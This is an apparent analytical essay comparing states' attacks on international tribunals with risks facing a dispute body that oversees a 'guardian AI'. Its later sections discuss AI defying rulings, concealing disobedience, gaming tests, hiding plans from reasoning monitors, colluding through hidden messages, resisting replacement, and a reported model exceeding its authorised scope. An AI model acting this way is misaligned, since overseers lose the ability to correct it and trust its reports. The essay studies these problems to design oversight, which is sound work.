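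The Appellate Body wrote a rule, Rule 15, that let its members finish their appeals after their terms ended. USTR objected that only governments could extend a term. It also saw a conflict of interest, because former members kept drawing a stipend and daily fees while their cases stayed open. Judges at the International Court of Justice also finish the cases they have begun, but states wrote that rule into the court's statute. Still, the United States did not object to Rule 15 for about twenty years, and its block on new appointments then made the tribunal depend on the rule even more.

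The argument about precedent began with zeroing. In December 2007 a panel hearing a Mexican complaint about American steel duties refused to follow the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. The Appellate Body reversed the panel in 2008 and said that panels should follow its interpretations unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. USTR pointed out that the phrase does not appear in any WTO agreement, and that the treaties reserve authoritative interpretation for the members. Under the Appellate Body's rule, a government could be held to an interpretation from a case it had taken no part in.

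Defenders of precedent usually argue that exporters need to know the rules. If every panel started afresh, the outcome would depend on who sat on it. The rule was also not absolute. In 2019 a panel gave reasons for departing from the earlier rulings and allowed zeroing in one type of calculation. Canada appealed, but the Appellate Body lost its quorum before deciding the case.

American officials also disliked the Appellate Body's definition of a "public body", which determines whether cheap steel or credit from a state-owned company can count as a subsidy. USTR wanted the term to cover any company a government controls. The Appellate Body asked whether the company exercised governmental authority, which is harder to prove against China. The European Union and Japan shared this objection and joined the United States in a January 2020 statement that the Appellate Body's reading weakened the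 rules on subsidies.

Other members and some scholars defended the tribunal without claiming it was perfect. The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* lists their main arguments: the tribunal was short of resources, the treaty provisions were vague, and interpreting any treaty leaves judges some room. In *WTO Dispute Settlement Body*, a statement to the other members, the UK government said it had listened carefully to the concerns and still wanted the seats filled.

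At a meeting in October 2026, the United States identified 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of the Appellate Body creating new rights or obligations. It cited them again in November, as the WTO reported, and called the breaches systemic. The United States made this count itself, based on its own reading of each treaty article, and the two sides disagree about how to read those articles.

### The case against investment arbitrators

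Critics of investor-state arbitration accuse the arbitrators of inconsistency, bias and excessive awards. Inconsistency is the easiest to prove. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, invested in a Czech television station and lost control of it. He sued the Czech Republic under an American treaty, and his Dutch company sued over the same events under a Dutch one. In September 2001, within ten days of each other, a tribunal in London awarded Lauder nothing and a tribunal in Stockholm found the Czech Republic liable to his company. The country later had to pay about $270 million plus interest. No appeals tribunal existed to choose between the two rulings.

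People suspect arbitrators of bias largely because the parties choose them, and an arbitrator who disappoints the side that chose him may not get another appointment. In 2011 Albert Jan van den Berg, himself a prominent arbitrator, looked at 34 dissents in about 150 investment cases and found that nearly all favoured the party that had appointed the dissenter. Some arbitrators also work as lawyers in other investment cases, where they might benefit from a legal argument they had accepted as arbitrators.

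It is harder to show that the whole system favours investors. Gus Van Harten found in 2012 that arbitrators tended to resolve unclear questions about their own jurisdiction in the investor's favour, especially if the investor came from a major Western economy. Susan Franck's 2009 study found no reliable link between a state's level of development and its chance of losing. By UNCTAD's count, states had won more of the concluded cases than investors had by the end of 2023. That doesn't settle the question either, because investors may bring many weak claims, and a state that wins is only freed from the claim and still has to pay its lawyers.

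The size of the awards is a separate objection, because a tribunal can be right about liability and still order a ruinous payment. In July 2019 arbitrators ordered Pakistan to pay Tethyan Copper about $5.8 billion after a province had refused the company a mining licence. Tethyan had spent a little over $200 million on the project. Most of the award was for lost profits from the unbuilt mine, and the total nearly matched a $6 billion loan that the International Monetary Fund had just approved for Pakistan. Buyers and sellers normally value a working business by its expected profits, but this method is much more speculative for a mine that doesn't exist.

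### The case that powerful states refuse to be bound

USTR cited America's losses as evidence against the tribunal. By February 2020 other members had filed 155 disputes against the United States, more than a quarter of the total, and USTR cited analyses in which up to about 90% had led to a finding against the country. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), a reply posted on a trade law blog, cited the same losses as evidence that it was the United States that chronically broke the rules.

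A high loss rate is weak evidence for either side, because governments mostly bring cases they expect to win. The White House's own *Economic Report of the President* for 2018 put the American success rate as a complainant at 85.7%, against 84.4% for all complainants. USTR's claim that the WTO had ruled against the United States five or six times a year also looks too high. It is correct only if all 155 disputes reached a ruling (155 × 0.9 / 25 ≈ 5.6). Across the whole system, about 56% of disputes went to adjudication, which would put the figure closer to three a year.

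The timing of departures is more suggestive. After losing the *Avena* case over Mexican prisoners, the United States left the protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights. It had earlier used the same protocol to sue Iran over the seizure of its embassy in Tehran. In October 2018 the United States announced it was ending a friendship treaty with Iran, on the same day the court used that treaty to order it to ease some sanctions. Smaller countries do this too. In 2012, eight days after the court redrew the sea border between Colombia and Nicaragua, Colombia gave notice that it was leaving the treaty that had let Nicaragua sue it.

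American officials now object to more than particular rulings. Kanth (2025), in *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty*, reported that they defended blocking the appointments for the 90th time by saying Washington would pursue its interests while preserving its sovereignty. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), they warned against rules that Congress has not approved and suggested that members reflect on whether a reformed system is possible at all. The United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) cites Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's speech "Don't Let International Law Get in the Way of Peace and Prosperity". He gave it on 24 February 2026, the day his government appealed into the void over its clean energy tax credits.

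The most direct attack has been on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people who worked on its cases involving Americans or close US allies. His administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor that month, and judges in June, August and December. By the end of the year it had sanctioned three prosecutors and eight of the court's eighteen judges. Most of the sanctioned judges had either allowed an investigation into American forces in Afghanistan or ruled in the case over Gaza, in which the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The two judges sanctioned in December had just voted to reject an Israeli appeal.

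The sanctions freeze any American assets the judges have and forbid American companies to serve them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* that companies had closed his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Members of a dispute body would be just as exposed if they relied on the guardian AI's operators for banking or communication.

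The United States argues that neither it nor Israel has consented to the ICC's jurisdiction by joining, so the court has no business judging their citizens. The court answers that Afghanistan and Palestine have joined, and that its statute covers crimes committed on a member's territory, whoever commits them. A state can reasonably dispute that reading, but punishing judges for their votes goes well beyond disputing it, because it gives later judges reason to fear personal consequences for theirs. Washington has reversed course before, when President Biden in April 2021 lifted sanctions that Trump had imposed on two court officials the previous year.

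### Why a court can't have everything

People who accuse a tribunal of overreach usually want more control over its judges, while its defenders want governments to leave the judges alone. The American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in 2017 that a court's designers can't fully satisfy both, at least if they also want the public to know how each judge voted. They called this the Judicial Trilemma, and defined its three values narrowly:

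- **Independence** is the freedom of judges to decide cases on the facts and the law.
- **Accountability** means structural checks on judges, above all the need to win reappointment or re-election.
- **Transparency** means that outsiders can identify each judge's position, for example through signed dissents.

A court can have at most two of judicial independence, accountability and transparency in full. Suppose a judge wants a second term, and her government decides whether she gets one and can read her votes. She then has a reason to vote as it wishes. Hiding her votes helps protect her independence because the government doesn't know what to punish, but it gives up transparency. Barring a second term also helps because the government has no reappointment to withhold, but it gives up accountability.

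| Court | Judges' terms | Are individual votes public? | Value most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| WTO Appellate Body | Four years, renewable once | No, and dissents are rare and anonymous | Transparency |

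Dunoff and Pollack interviewed nineteen current and former judges, along with court officials, at these four courts. They argue that judges who have renewable terms and whose votes are public face a standing threat, which they recognise and try to manage. They do not claim that these judges actually bend to governments. The argument depends on judges caring about reappointment, and many do seek another term.

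The United States refused to reappoint Seung Wha Chang to the Appellate Body in 2016, holding him responsible for reports he had signed jointly with others. The body's opinions were anonymous, which in theory should have protected him. The *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes the refusal to reappoint him as securing his accountability while compromising his independence. Anonymity therefore protects a judge only if governments are unwilling to punish him for decisions he might have opposed in private.

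The definition of accountability is too narrow, because a judge can also answer to the public by giving reasons, and to governments if they can change the law after a bad ruling. Reappointment gives power to whoever controls it, and at the WTO one member could refuse Chang a second term even though no other member openly supported the refusal. The tribunal was therefore accountable mainly to the government most willing to block a reappointment.

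### Should governments control the judges?

In 2005 the law professors Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that control by governments can be good for a tribunal. In their account, two states that would both rather settle a dispute than fight need a neutral person to tell them what happened and what their treaty requires. An arbitrator who hopes to be hired again has a reason to find an answer both states will accept, and Posner and Yoo called tribunals of this kind dependent. A permanent judge with a secure job can pursue her own ideals or favour the interests of other states, and governments will then ignore her rulings or stop bringing cases.

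Posner and Yoo compared how often states used various tribunals and obeyed their rulings, and found no sign that the more independent ones did better. Independence had not won the International Court of Justice wider acceptance, since a smaller share of states accepted its general jurisdiction than in its early years. The European courts worked well, but they set these aside because the courts belonged to a project of political union that the rest of the world had not joined.

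Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They objected that Posner and Yoo had left out too many courts, including successful ones, and that compliance rates can't be used to rank tribunals that hear very different cases. They also asked why governments kept creating independent courts if dependent ones served them better.

Helfer and Slaughter argued that a government gets more from a treaty if its partners trust its promises, and that the promises are easier to trust if someone else decides whether the government has kept them. Governments therefore make a tribunal formally independent but keep ways to restrain it. They can write a narrow mandate, control appointments and funding, issue their own interpretation of the treaty, or leave. Helfer and Slaughter called this constrained independence.

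Events since then have raised problems for both sides. The Appellate Body had compulsory jurisdiction and standing judges, and its most powerful member turned against it, as Posner and Yoo might have expected. But governments had used it heavily for two decades before that, and it failed through the veto they had kept over appointments, so its independence can't fully explain its failure. Investor-state arbitration is much closer to the dependent model, because the two sides pick the arbitrators for each case. Governments have attacked it at least as widely, and one of their main complaints is that arbitrators are too eager for the next appointment. Posner and Yoo could answer that governments have less control here than in a case between two states, because investors also choose arbitrators and states consent years in advance.

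Helfer and Slaughter listed the restraints but said less about what would happen if one government used a restraint to stop a court altogether, as happened at the WTO in 2019.

### What backlash research adds

Mikael Rask Madsen, Pola Cebulak and Micha Wiebusch (2018) distinguish pushback from backlash. Pushback is ordinary criticism that aims to change the direction of a court's rulings while accepting its right to make them. Backlash attacks the court's authority, for example by trying to close it or strip its powers. American complaints about zeroing began as pushback, with appeals, speeches and proposals for reform, but the refusal to fill any seat was backlash. The distinction is useful, but it describes events more than it explains them, and a government may move from one to the other without changing its arguments.

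Karen Alter, James Gathii and Laurence Helfer (2016) compared three African regional courts that had each angered a member government.

In West Africa, a court found that The Gambia had unlawfully detained one journalist and tortured another. The Gambia proposed limiting the court's power to hear human rights cases, but the other governments rejected this. In East Africa, a court stopped Kenya's delegates from taking their seats in a regional assembly because Kenya had not properly elected them. Kenya failed to abolish the court but won changes including a short deadline for private complaints and new grounds for removing judges. In southern Africa, Zimbabwe got the SADC Tribunal suspended after it ruled for white farmers.

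The researchers attribute the different outcomes mainly to who defended the courts. In West Africa, campaign groups and regional officials mobilised early, and governments had to consult experts and ministers before changing the court's powers. Zimbabwe could take its case to a meeting of presidents before much opposition had formed. With only three cases, other differences could matter too, such as how sympathetic the winning litigants looked to neighbouring governments. But national power alone can't explain whether a backlash works, because The Gambia and Zimbabwe were both weak countries by world standards and only Zimbabwe succeeded.

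Erik Voeten (2020) connected backlash to populism, a style of politics that claims to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite. International courts often protect people whom populist leaders campaign against, such as foreign companies, landowners or unpopular minorities. A leader can then present the judgment as proof that outsiders are on the elite's side. Voeten found that many backlashes followed judgments of this sort, and Zimbabwe's land seizures and Venezuela's nationalisations both fit. He offered his survey as evidence that the argument is plausible, and it can't show how often populist governments lose such cases and do nothing. Populism also only partly explains the Appellate Body case, since the Obama administration blocked Chang's reappointment and the Biden administration continued Trump's block on appointments.

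### Which explanation fits the record?

Governments tend to attack tribunals after losing cases. They would do this whether the judges were making bad decisions or the governments couldn't accept good ones, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the timing alone. Other evidence is more useful for telling them apart.

A government that sincerely objects to overreach should sometimes object to rulings that did it no harm, as the United States did when it refused to reappoint Chang. It cited four reports. It had lost two of those cases, but it had won a third, against India over farm imports, and the fourth was a dispute between Panama and Argentina. In that one, it complained that the judges had discussed questions they did not need to decide. This is good evidence that its legal objections were sincere, at least in 2016.

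Overreach can't be the whole problem, because the United States has also failed to comply with a ruling that kept within the tribunal's mandate. In 2000 a WTO panel found that American copyright law let too many bars and shops play music without paying for it. The United States did not appeal, so the Appellate Body played no part in the ruling. The United States paid the European Union about $3.3 million to cover three years, but never changed the law. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative was still telling the WTO that it would consult Congress.

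The European Union has a similar record. In 2006 it lost a case over its approvals of genetically modified crops, also without an appeal, and *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) includes yet another item on its progress. Both delays suggest that a powerful member can go decades without fully complying with an inconvenient ruling, whether or not the judges overstepped, though neither delay looks like open defiance.

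A sincere critic of overreach should also cooperate more when others offer to fix it. David Walker's draft compromise of October 2019 would have restated the 90-day limit and allowed extensions only if the parties agreed. It would also have barred judges from taking new appeals in the last 60 days of their terms, confirmed that they could not review facts, and stated that their rulings created no precedent. The United States rejected it, asking why judges who had ignored the old rules would obey the same rules written down again.

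That was a fair question in 2019, but it is a less convincing reason for refusing every alternative since. The United States has not joined the MPIA, even though the MPIA's members wrote its rules partly to meet American complaints. A government that objected only to the Appellate Body's mistakes could accept a panel report or agree to a narrower kind of appeal. Instead the United States has kept appealing to an Appellate Body that can no longer hear cases.

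So overreach probably explains how the American campaign began, but a refusal to be bound explains much better why it has lasted. By contrast, critics of investment arbitration have documented real faults in how it works, and several governments that ended treaties later signed new ones that included arbitration. Zimbabwe's attack on the SADC Tribunal was much closer to pure refusal, since even the consultants the region's leaders hired had sided with the tribunal.

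The WTO's members also made the American dispute harder to resolve than necessary. In most countries, a parliament that dislikes a court's reading of a statute can amend it. WTO members can rarely amend their treaties this way, because they negotiate by consensus and any member that gained from the ruling can object. Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, told the Senate Finance Committee (2020) that the strength of the dispute system had added to an imbalance in the organisation. The treaties let three quarters of the members adopt a binding interpretation, which could have overturned the rulings on zeroing, but members have never used that power. Most members opposed zeroing, so the United States would have struggled to find the votes.

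## Does the comparison between states and a guardian AI hold?

States have weakened tribunals by blocking appointments, ignoring judgments and withdrawing consent. Two premises would carry this history over to a guardian AI:

1. A tribunal loses force when the party it judges controls who sits on it, whether anyone carries out its rulings, or which cases it can hear.
2. A guardian AI, or the people who run it, would control at least one of these.

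If both premises are true, a dispute body over a guardian AI would be vulnerable in the same way the tribunals were. Neither Rost nor Kolt makes this argument, so each premise needs testing against the history of the tribunals and what is known about AI.

A guardian AI can block complaints by controlling any one of three steps, because a remedy requires all of them. Someone has to hear the complaint, the body has to have jurisdiction, and someone has to carry out the ruling. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the body has judges to hear the complaint and a 95% chance that it has jurisdiction, but the AI carries out only 10% of the rulings against it. A justified complaint then leads to a remedy about 9% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10). Making the first two steps certain would raise that to only 10%.

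### Does control make a tribunal weak?

The premise about control is too strong as worded. Libya held the Aouzou Strip and Nigeria held Bakassi when the International Court of Justice ruled against them, and both eventually left. Because they controlled whether the rulings were carried out, they could choose whether to obey, and they chose based on their other interests. The United States had the same choice in the Nicaragua case and refused to obey.

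Any ICSID member can withdraw its consent to future cases, but not to a case already under way. The American veto over WTO judges did much more damage, partly because the United States could use it at any time, including after seeing how the judges ruled.

A premise that fits the cases better is that a tribunal is at a party's mercy if the party, after learning that it will probably lose, can still obstruct the tribunal and would gain by doing so. This makes the argument harder to complete, because it now depends on what a guardian AI or its operators would want as well as what they could do.

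### What would a guardian AI control?

A guardian AI's job would give it control over whether rulings are carried out. An AI that can lock a laboratory can also refuse to unlock it, and the only doubt is whether people could take that control back. Under the definition of bounded superintelligent authority, human institutions can suspend or replace the AI, but Rost warns that a formal override is not enough if nobody has the practical capacity to use it.

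*Treaty-Following AI*, a law article that proposes building AI agents to obey treaties, offers a more hopeful view of the off switch. Governments control soldiers and officials mainly by threatening to punish them later, but an AI system always needs computers to run on, so whoever runs those computers can, at least in principle, halt it mid-act. The article argues from this that states are legally responsible for their AI agents. It does not consider an AI that could defend its own servers, and halting the guardian AI would still leave the laboratory locked.

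The premise about what the AI would control holds whether or not the off switch works. If the switch works, its owner controls execution, and if it fails, the AI does.

The comparison is weaker for appointments to the overseeing body, because an AI has no say in them unless someone gives it one, although the states or companies that sponsor it probably would. It holds partly for jurisdiction, since the AI might help to interpret its own mandate. Kolt warns that an AI with influence over the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient, and points out that Anthropic includes several of its Claude models in the author list of the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

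*Treaty-Following AI* describes how an AI agent might exempt itself from a treaty by reasoning that treaties bind only states and that it is neither a state nor legally part of one. To prevent this, the article suggests that the treaty name the AI systems it covers and declare that the states deploying them are responsible for what those systems do.

### The AI as defiant state, judged enforcer or instrument

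A guardian AI could behave like a defiant state by losing a case, rejecting the ruling and carrying on, even if it is minimally aligned, as Rost assumes. Suppose the dispute body orders the AI to reopen the sealed laboratory, but the AI still sees a 5% chance that the laboratory is making a pandemic virus. A mandate to prevent pandemics would then give the AI a reason to disobey. Its designers could prevent such disobedience by ranking obedience to the dispute body above preventing harm, but many people would find that ranking hard to defend when the laboratory might cause a pandemic.

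The AI is also an enforcer, and international tribunals have rarely judged one. A state that loses at the WTO is normally just a party to the case. The closest match is a permanent member of the Security Council, which can veto enforcement of a judgment against itself. National courts judge the police, but they can call on other officers to carry out the ruling, and a policeman who ignores it may lose his job.

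Kolt also warns that an AI system that detected and punished every minor infraction might penalise people who wanted to challenge a rule before they could get to court. The community with the sealed laboratory has to prepare its complaint while its opponent controls the power supply. The comparison with states understates the problem in this respect, because a state that loses a trade dispute usually can't cut off the winner's electricity.

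States or companies that oppose the dispute body could also use the AI against it, even if the AI itself has no objection to the body. Kolt warns that AI enforcement could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls it. A company could have its agents enforce only the laws that suit its business, and an authoritarian government could use such agents against dissenters. Here the comparison is almost literal, since states have already obstructed tribunals for similar motives.

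An obedient AI would make the obstruction easier. A government that defies a court needs people to carry out its orders, and some of them will refuse, talk to journalists or worry about being prosecuted later. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that an agent loyal only to its principal would have much less reason to do any of this. It cites experiments in which machine agents went along with requests to cheat far more often than people did.

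A guardian AI could obey every ruling promptly and in full and still leave people without a remedy. Suppose its sponsors stop appointing judges, and the seats empty as terms run out. No test of the AI's behaviour would find anything wrong, but no judge would be left to hear the new complaint about the laboratory, so the doors would stay locked.

The AI's designers could try to get around the sponsors by having the AI reopen any site whose complaint went unheard for, say, six months. But then a community that really was making a virus could get its site reopened if its allies among the sponsors kept the seats empty. Better alignment of the AI can't solve this, because the fault lies with the sponsors.

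The conclusion that a dispute body would be vulnerable "in the same way" as existing tribunals is therefore largely right about seats and jurisdiction, because the sponsors would do most of the obstructing there. The behavior of states is a much poorer guide to whether the AI itself would carry out rulings, because some of its reasons to obey might be stronger than a state's and others weaker.

### Building the AI to obey

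The most hopeful difference is that engineers might be able to build obedience in. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that generally follow their state's instructions but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. It builds on an earlier proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for AI that follows domestic law. One way to do it, using AI models that reason in writing before they act, would have the agent go through these steps:

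1. It looks for ways in which its goal or plan might break the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and works out the plausible readings of them.
3. If the text leaves doubt, it consults other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty designates.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and compares this with the level of legal risk that the treaty's members have agreed to accept.
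5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal. Otherwise it can go ahead.

The treaty would limit which goals and actions the agent can accept, so its obedience would not depend on respect for the law, fear of punishment, concern for its reputation or hope that others will obey in return. The article discusses agents that do a state's military, economic or intelligence work. Its idea extends naturally enough to an AI that enforces rules on other people, because the dispute body's orders could become part of the text that the AI checks before it acts.

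If this worked, it would solve the problem of getting every part of an institution to follow a ruling its leaders accept, which states have never done. President Bush accepted the *Avena* ruling but could not make Texas follow it. A company whose AI was built this way could accept a ruling and expect every copy of the system to follow it by the next day.

Whether it can work for a very capable AI is an open question. Rost sees three main ways to make such an AI accept correction, and finds a problem with each. Developers could give it a real commitment to accepting correction, but that requires solving the alignment problem, which is still unsolved. They could build constraints that hold however clever the system becomes, but nobody has shown how. Or the AI could be too weak to escape its constraints, but then it would lack the capability that was the reason for giving it the job. Rost also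 allows that the AI might work out for itself that it governs better when people trust it, and accept correction for that reason.

Overseers would also have to know whether the AI was really following the rules. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between people who only want to avoid penalties and people who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct. An AI with the second attitude would obey even when nobody was watching. That attitude is hard to measure, because AI systems tend to find ways to pass a test without having the quality it is meant to measure.

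The agent's written reasoning may not help much. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses work by the law professors Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who asked language models what customary international law requires on particular questions. The models gave plausible answers and correctly said that a lawyer should look at what states do and what they accept as law. When the professors pressed them on how they had reached their answers, the models turned out to have run a general literature search and used sources such as reports by non-profit groups. In other experiments, researchers penalised models for openly planning misbehaviour in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out.

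*Treaty-Following AI* accepts that today's agents are too brittle and unreliable for the job, and recent news supports this. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model planned for October, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at respecting limits.

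British government testers had found something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the underlying model. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes recognised that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The tests ran in a simulation with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, and the model may have realised it was in a simulation.

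This shows very little about a future guardian AI. Developers train these models to get past obstacles for a user, not to answer to a tribunal, and OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong and keep working on the model. Human testers also noticed the problem, but a guardian AI might be so capable that they would miss it. In that case, we could learn little from today's models, whether their results were good or bad. At most, the tests are a reason not to assume that a more capable system will respect its limits better.

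### Reciprocity, speed and retaliation

States obey rulings partly because they expect to need the tribunal themselves. Even the United States, a critic of the Appellate Body, won most of the cases it brought to the WTO. A guardian AI would not have this reason to support the dispute body, because it acts first and defends its actions later, and so would rarely, if ever, be the complainant.

Reputation is also a weaker restraint on a guardian AI than on a state. Rost discusses Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost argues that the Roman system worked while dictators had only a limited advantage over other people, lived among people who expected them to step down, and would suffer if they didn't. An AI far more capable than its overseers might meet none of these conditions.

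Regular reauthorisation would restore some of this pressure. If the AI or its operator wanted the mandate renewed, it would have a reason to obey the dispute body, but also a reason to hide any disobedience. The incentive to hide it would grow as the overseers became less able to detect it.

An AI can also make decisions much faster than a tribunal can review them. Suppose a guardian AI took 1,000 enforcement actions a day and the people affected challenged 1% of them. The tribunal would receive ten complaints a day, and in about two months it would have more than the 621 disputes that governments brought to the WTO in its first 29 years. The tribunal could hire more judges. It could also use AI to sort the complaints, but then it would be relying on AI to help judge an AI.

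The AI also has no equal that could retaliate against it, and no exports on which the winner of a dispute could raise tariffs. Kolt lists sanctions that might apply to AI agents, such as disabling them, modifying them or confiscating their assets, but doubts that they would work. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money, people may be unable to disable a system more capable than they are, and nobody knows whether the threat of sanctions would deter it.

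The lack of an equal that could retaliate against a guardian AI is a smaller loss than it looks, because retaliation has never helped weak countries much against strong ones, as Antigua discovered in its gambling case against the United States. The company or states behind the AI would also still have money, trade and reputations to lose. The lack of an equal matters most when the AI itself refuses to comply and its operators can't force it to.

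### When the checks fail together

Rost's most important claim is that a large capability asymmetry would weaken several safeguards at once. The argument uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's division of accountability into three parts. Transparency means outsiders can see what an institution does and why. Answerability means it has to justify its decisions to someone. Sanctions are the consequences it faces if it does badly.

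In human institutions, one of these safeguards can make up for another. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and politicians can replace her. They also have their own economists and can see whether prices are rising too fast. Rost argues that with an AI far more capable than its overseers, all three safeguards require the overseers to follow the AI's reasoning, which they can't do. They therefore can't assess its justifications or tell when it deserves a sanction, and it might be able to evade the sanction anyway.

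Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three safeguards alone fails to correct one abuse in five. If they fail independently, 0.8% of abuses go uncorrected (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on the overseers' understanding of the AI, and that understanding fails in one case in five, 20% of abuses go uncorrected, 25 times as many.

Courts can struggle even with simple software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates an offender's risk of reoffending, in sentencing. The developer kept its workings secret. According to Rost, the court couldn't compel the developer to disclose them and settled for restrictions such as warning judges about the program's limits. People could have understood COMPAS if they had been given access to its workings. Rost worries more about an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow even with full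 access, but accepts that the paper's conclusion would be less severe if better tools could make such reasoning intelligible.

Rost's claim is probably right about some of the questions a dispute body would face and too pessimistic about others. People don't need superhuman intelligence to check whether the laboratory doors are open or whether the AI gave the required notice. Judging whether a pattern of purchases really pointed to a virus is much harder, and that is what the community and the AI disagree about. Compliance can also be harder to check than it looks. Kolt warns that a very capable AI might avoid open violations while committing hidden ones. For example, it could unlock the doors as ordered and then quietly delay the laboratory's deliveries.

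The obvious reply is to use more than one AI. Rost's analysis assumes a single system, but the paper suggests that any workable proposal would probably need several with different objectives, each able to check the others. One AI could enforce the framework while another examined the enforcer's evidence and explained its weak points to the judges. The judges would then have help from a system closer to the enforcer's level of ability, and one system's failure would no longer make the whole arrangement fail.

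The reply works if the systems make different mistakes. Kolt doubts they would, because developers are likely to build most agents on a handful of underlying models, passing on the same flaws. Suppose the enforcer wrongly closes 100 laboratories, and the checking AI catches 90% of any mistakes it doesn't share. It catches 90 if the two have no flaws in common, but only 45 if half the closures come from a shared flaw. *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that AI agents could collude by hiding information in their messages to one another.

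Using separate developers and training would reduce these risks but would also bring in more companies and governments with their own interests. If each sponsor's AI could block the others, one determined sponsor might be able to stop everything, much as a single member can block appointments at the WTO.

### An AI that complies when it doesn't mind losing

Suppose a guardian AI carries out every ruling that has little effect on the goals it acquired in training and refuses all others. If it refuses only 2% of the rulings against it, it will comply 98% of the time. That is a higher rate than any study has found for final judgments of the International Court of Justice, but as with the court, easy cases could account for most of the compliance.

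The dispute body might not discover the problem for years. After 50 rulings against the AI, there is a 36% chance that none has touched anything the AI cares about (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The body would need about 149 such rulings to have a 95% chance of at least one that does. By comparison, Webb's study of the International Court of Justice covered 20 final judgments from roughly a decade.

With states, outsiders can guess which rulings will be hard to accept. Everyone could see that giving up Bakassi would be difficult for Nigeria, so its withdrawal was some evidence that it would comply with rulings it disliked. Kolt points out that an AI's motives may be quite unlike those of people or companies, which would make it hard to know which rulings the AI was reluctant to follow. Staging a difficult case to find out might not work, because AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and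 then behave differently.

A dispute body that corrected 98% of a guardian AI's mistakes would still be well worth having if the other 2% were no worse, but they might be much worse. Rost cites a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for an AI system tend to gain and keep power. An AI following such a strategy would be most likely to resist a ruling that narrowed its mandate or ordered its replacement. The body might issue such a ruling once in a decade, and until then it would have little way to tell this AI from one that would obey.

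## Design rules for a dispute body over an AI enforcer

A dispute body can't rely on a guardian AI's goodwill, because an obedient AI may look the same for years as one that has not yet lost a case that matters to its goals. The charter has to keep the body working even when the AI or its sponsors oppose this. The rules proposed here are inferences from failures at the WTO, the International Court of Justice, ICSID and the SADC Tribunal. All the rules have drawbacks, and some conflict with each other.

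### Filling seats without anyone's permission

The Appellate Body emptied because one government could object to every candidate and nobody else had the power to appoint. A charter can prevent this by naming a default appointing authority, an office that fills a seat when the usual appointers miss a deadline.

The wording of a clause that lets an outsider appoint members of a dispute body matters a great deal. After the Second World War, the peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania sent disputes to commissions of three. Each side would name one member, and the two sides would choose the third together. If they couldn't agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. When some of the wartime Allies accused the three countries of violating human rights, all three refused to name anyone. In March 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that they had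 to, and they ignored it. That July, in *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania* (1950), the court decided by eleven votes to two that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member if one side hadn't named its own. The judges saw their job as "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them", and the treaties let him step in when the sides disagreed about the third member, but not when one side refused to take part.

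A default appointment rule therefore has to cover every seat, including the respondent's own. ICSID's does, so a state that boycotts the process loses only its choice of arbitrator. Under ICSID's *Chapter IV*, the chairman may not fill the empty seat with a national of the respondent state or of the investor's home state.

Default appointment is routine in arbitration. The secretary-general of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague can, on request, appoint missing arbitrators, name someone else to do it, or decide challenges to arbitrators. The secretary-general had received more than a thousand such requests by June 2026, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026). There were 39 in 2019 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Annual Reports*) and 51 in 2024 (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2025).

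Default appointment can also produce a ruling against a great power, but it can't force that power to comply. China refused to take part when the Philippines sued it over the South China Sea in 2013, so the president of the Law of the Sea tribunal appointed four of the five arbitrators. In 2016 they ruled largely for the Philippines, and China rejected the award.

Replacing judges can also allow a long case to continue. Ukraine sued Russia in April 2019 over three naval vessels it had seized near the Kerch Strait. By February 2026, four arbitrators, including the president, had left the tribunal and been replaced. One vacancy lasted almost eight months, and the case was still pending in June 2026. A dispute body over an AI would need much shorter deadlines.

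The charter should also let judges stay until someone replaces them. The International Court of Justice's statute has this rule, known as holdover. It has a gap, since a judge who dies or resigns leaves an empty seat anyway, but it greatly slows a blockade. Suppose the judges on a seven-seat bench each leave through death, illness or resignation at a rate of one in ten per year. The bench would take, on average,

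10 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 10.9 years

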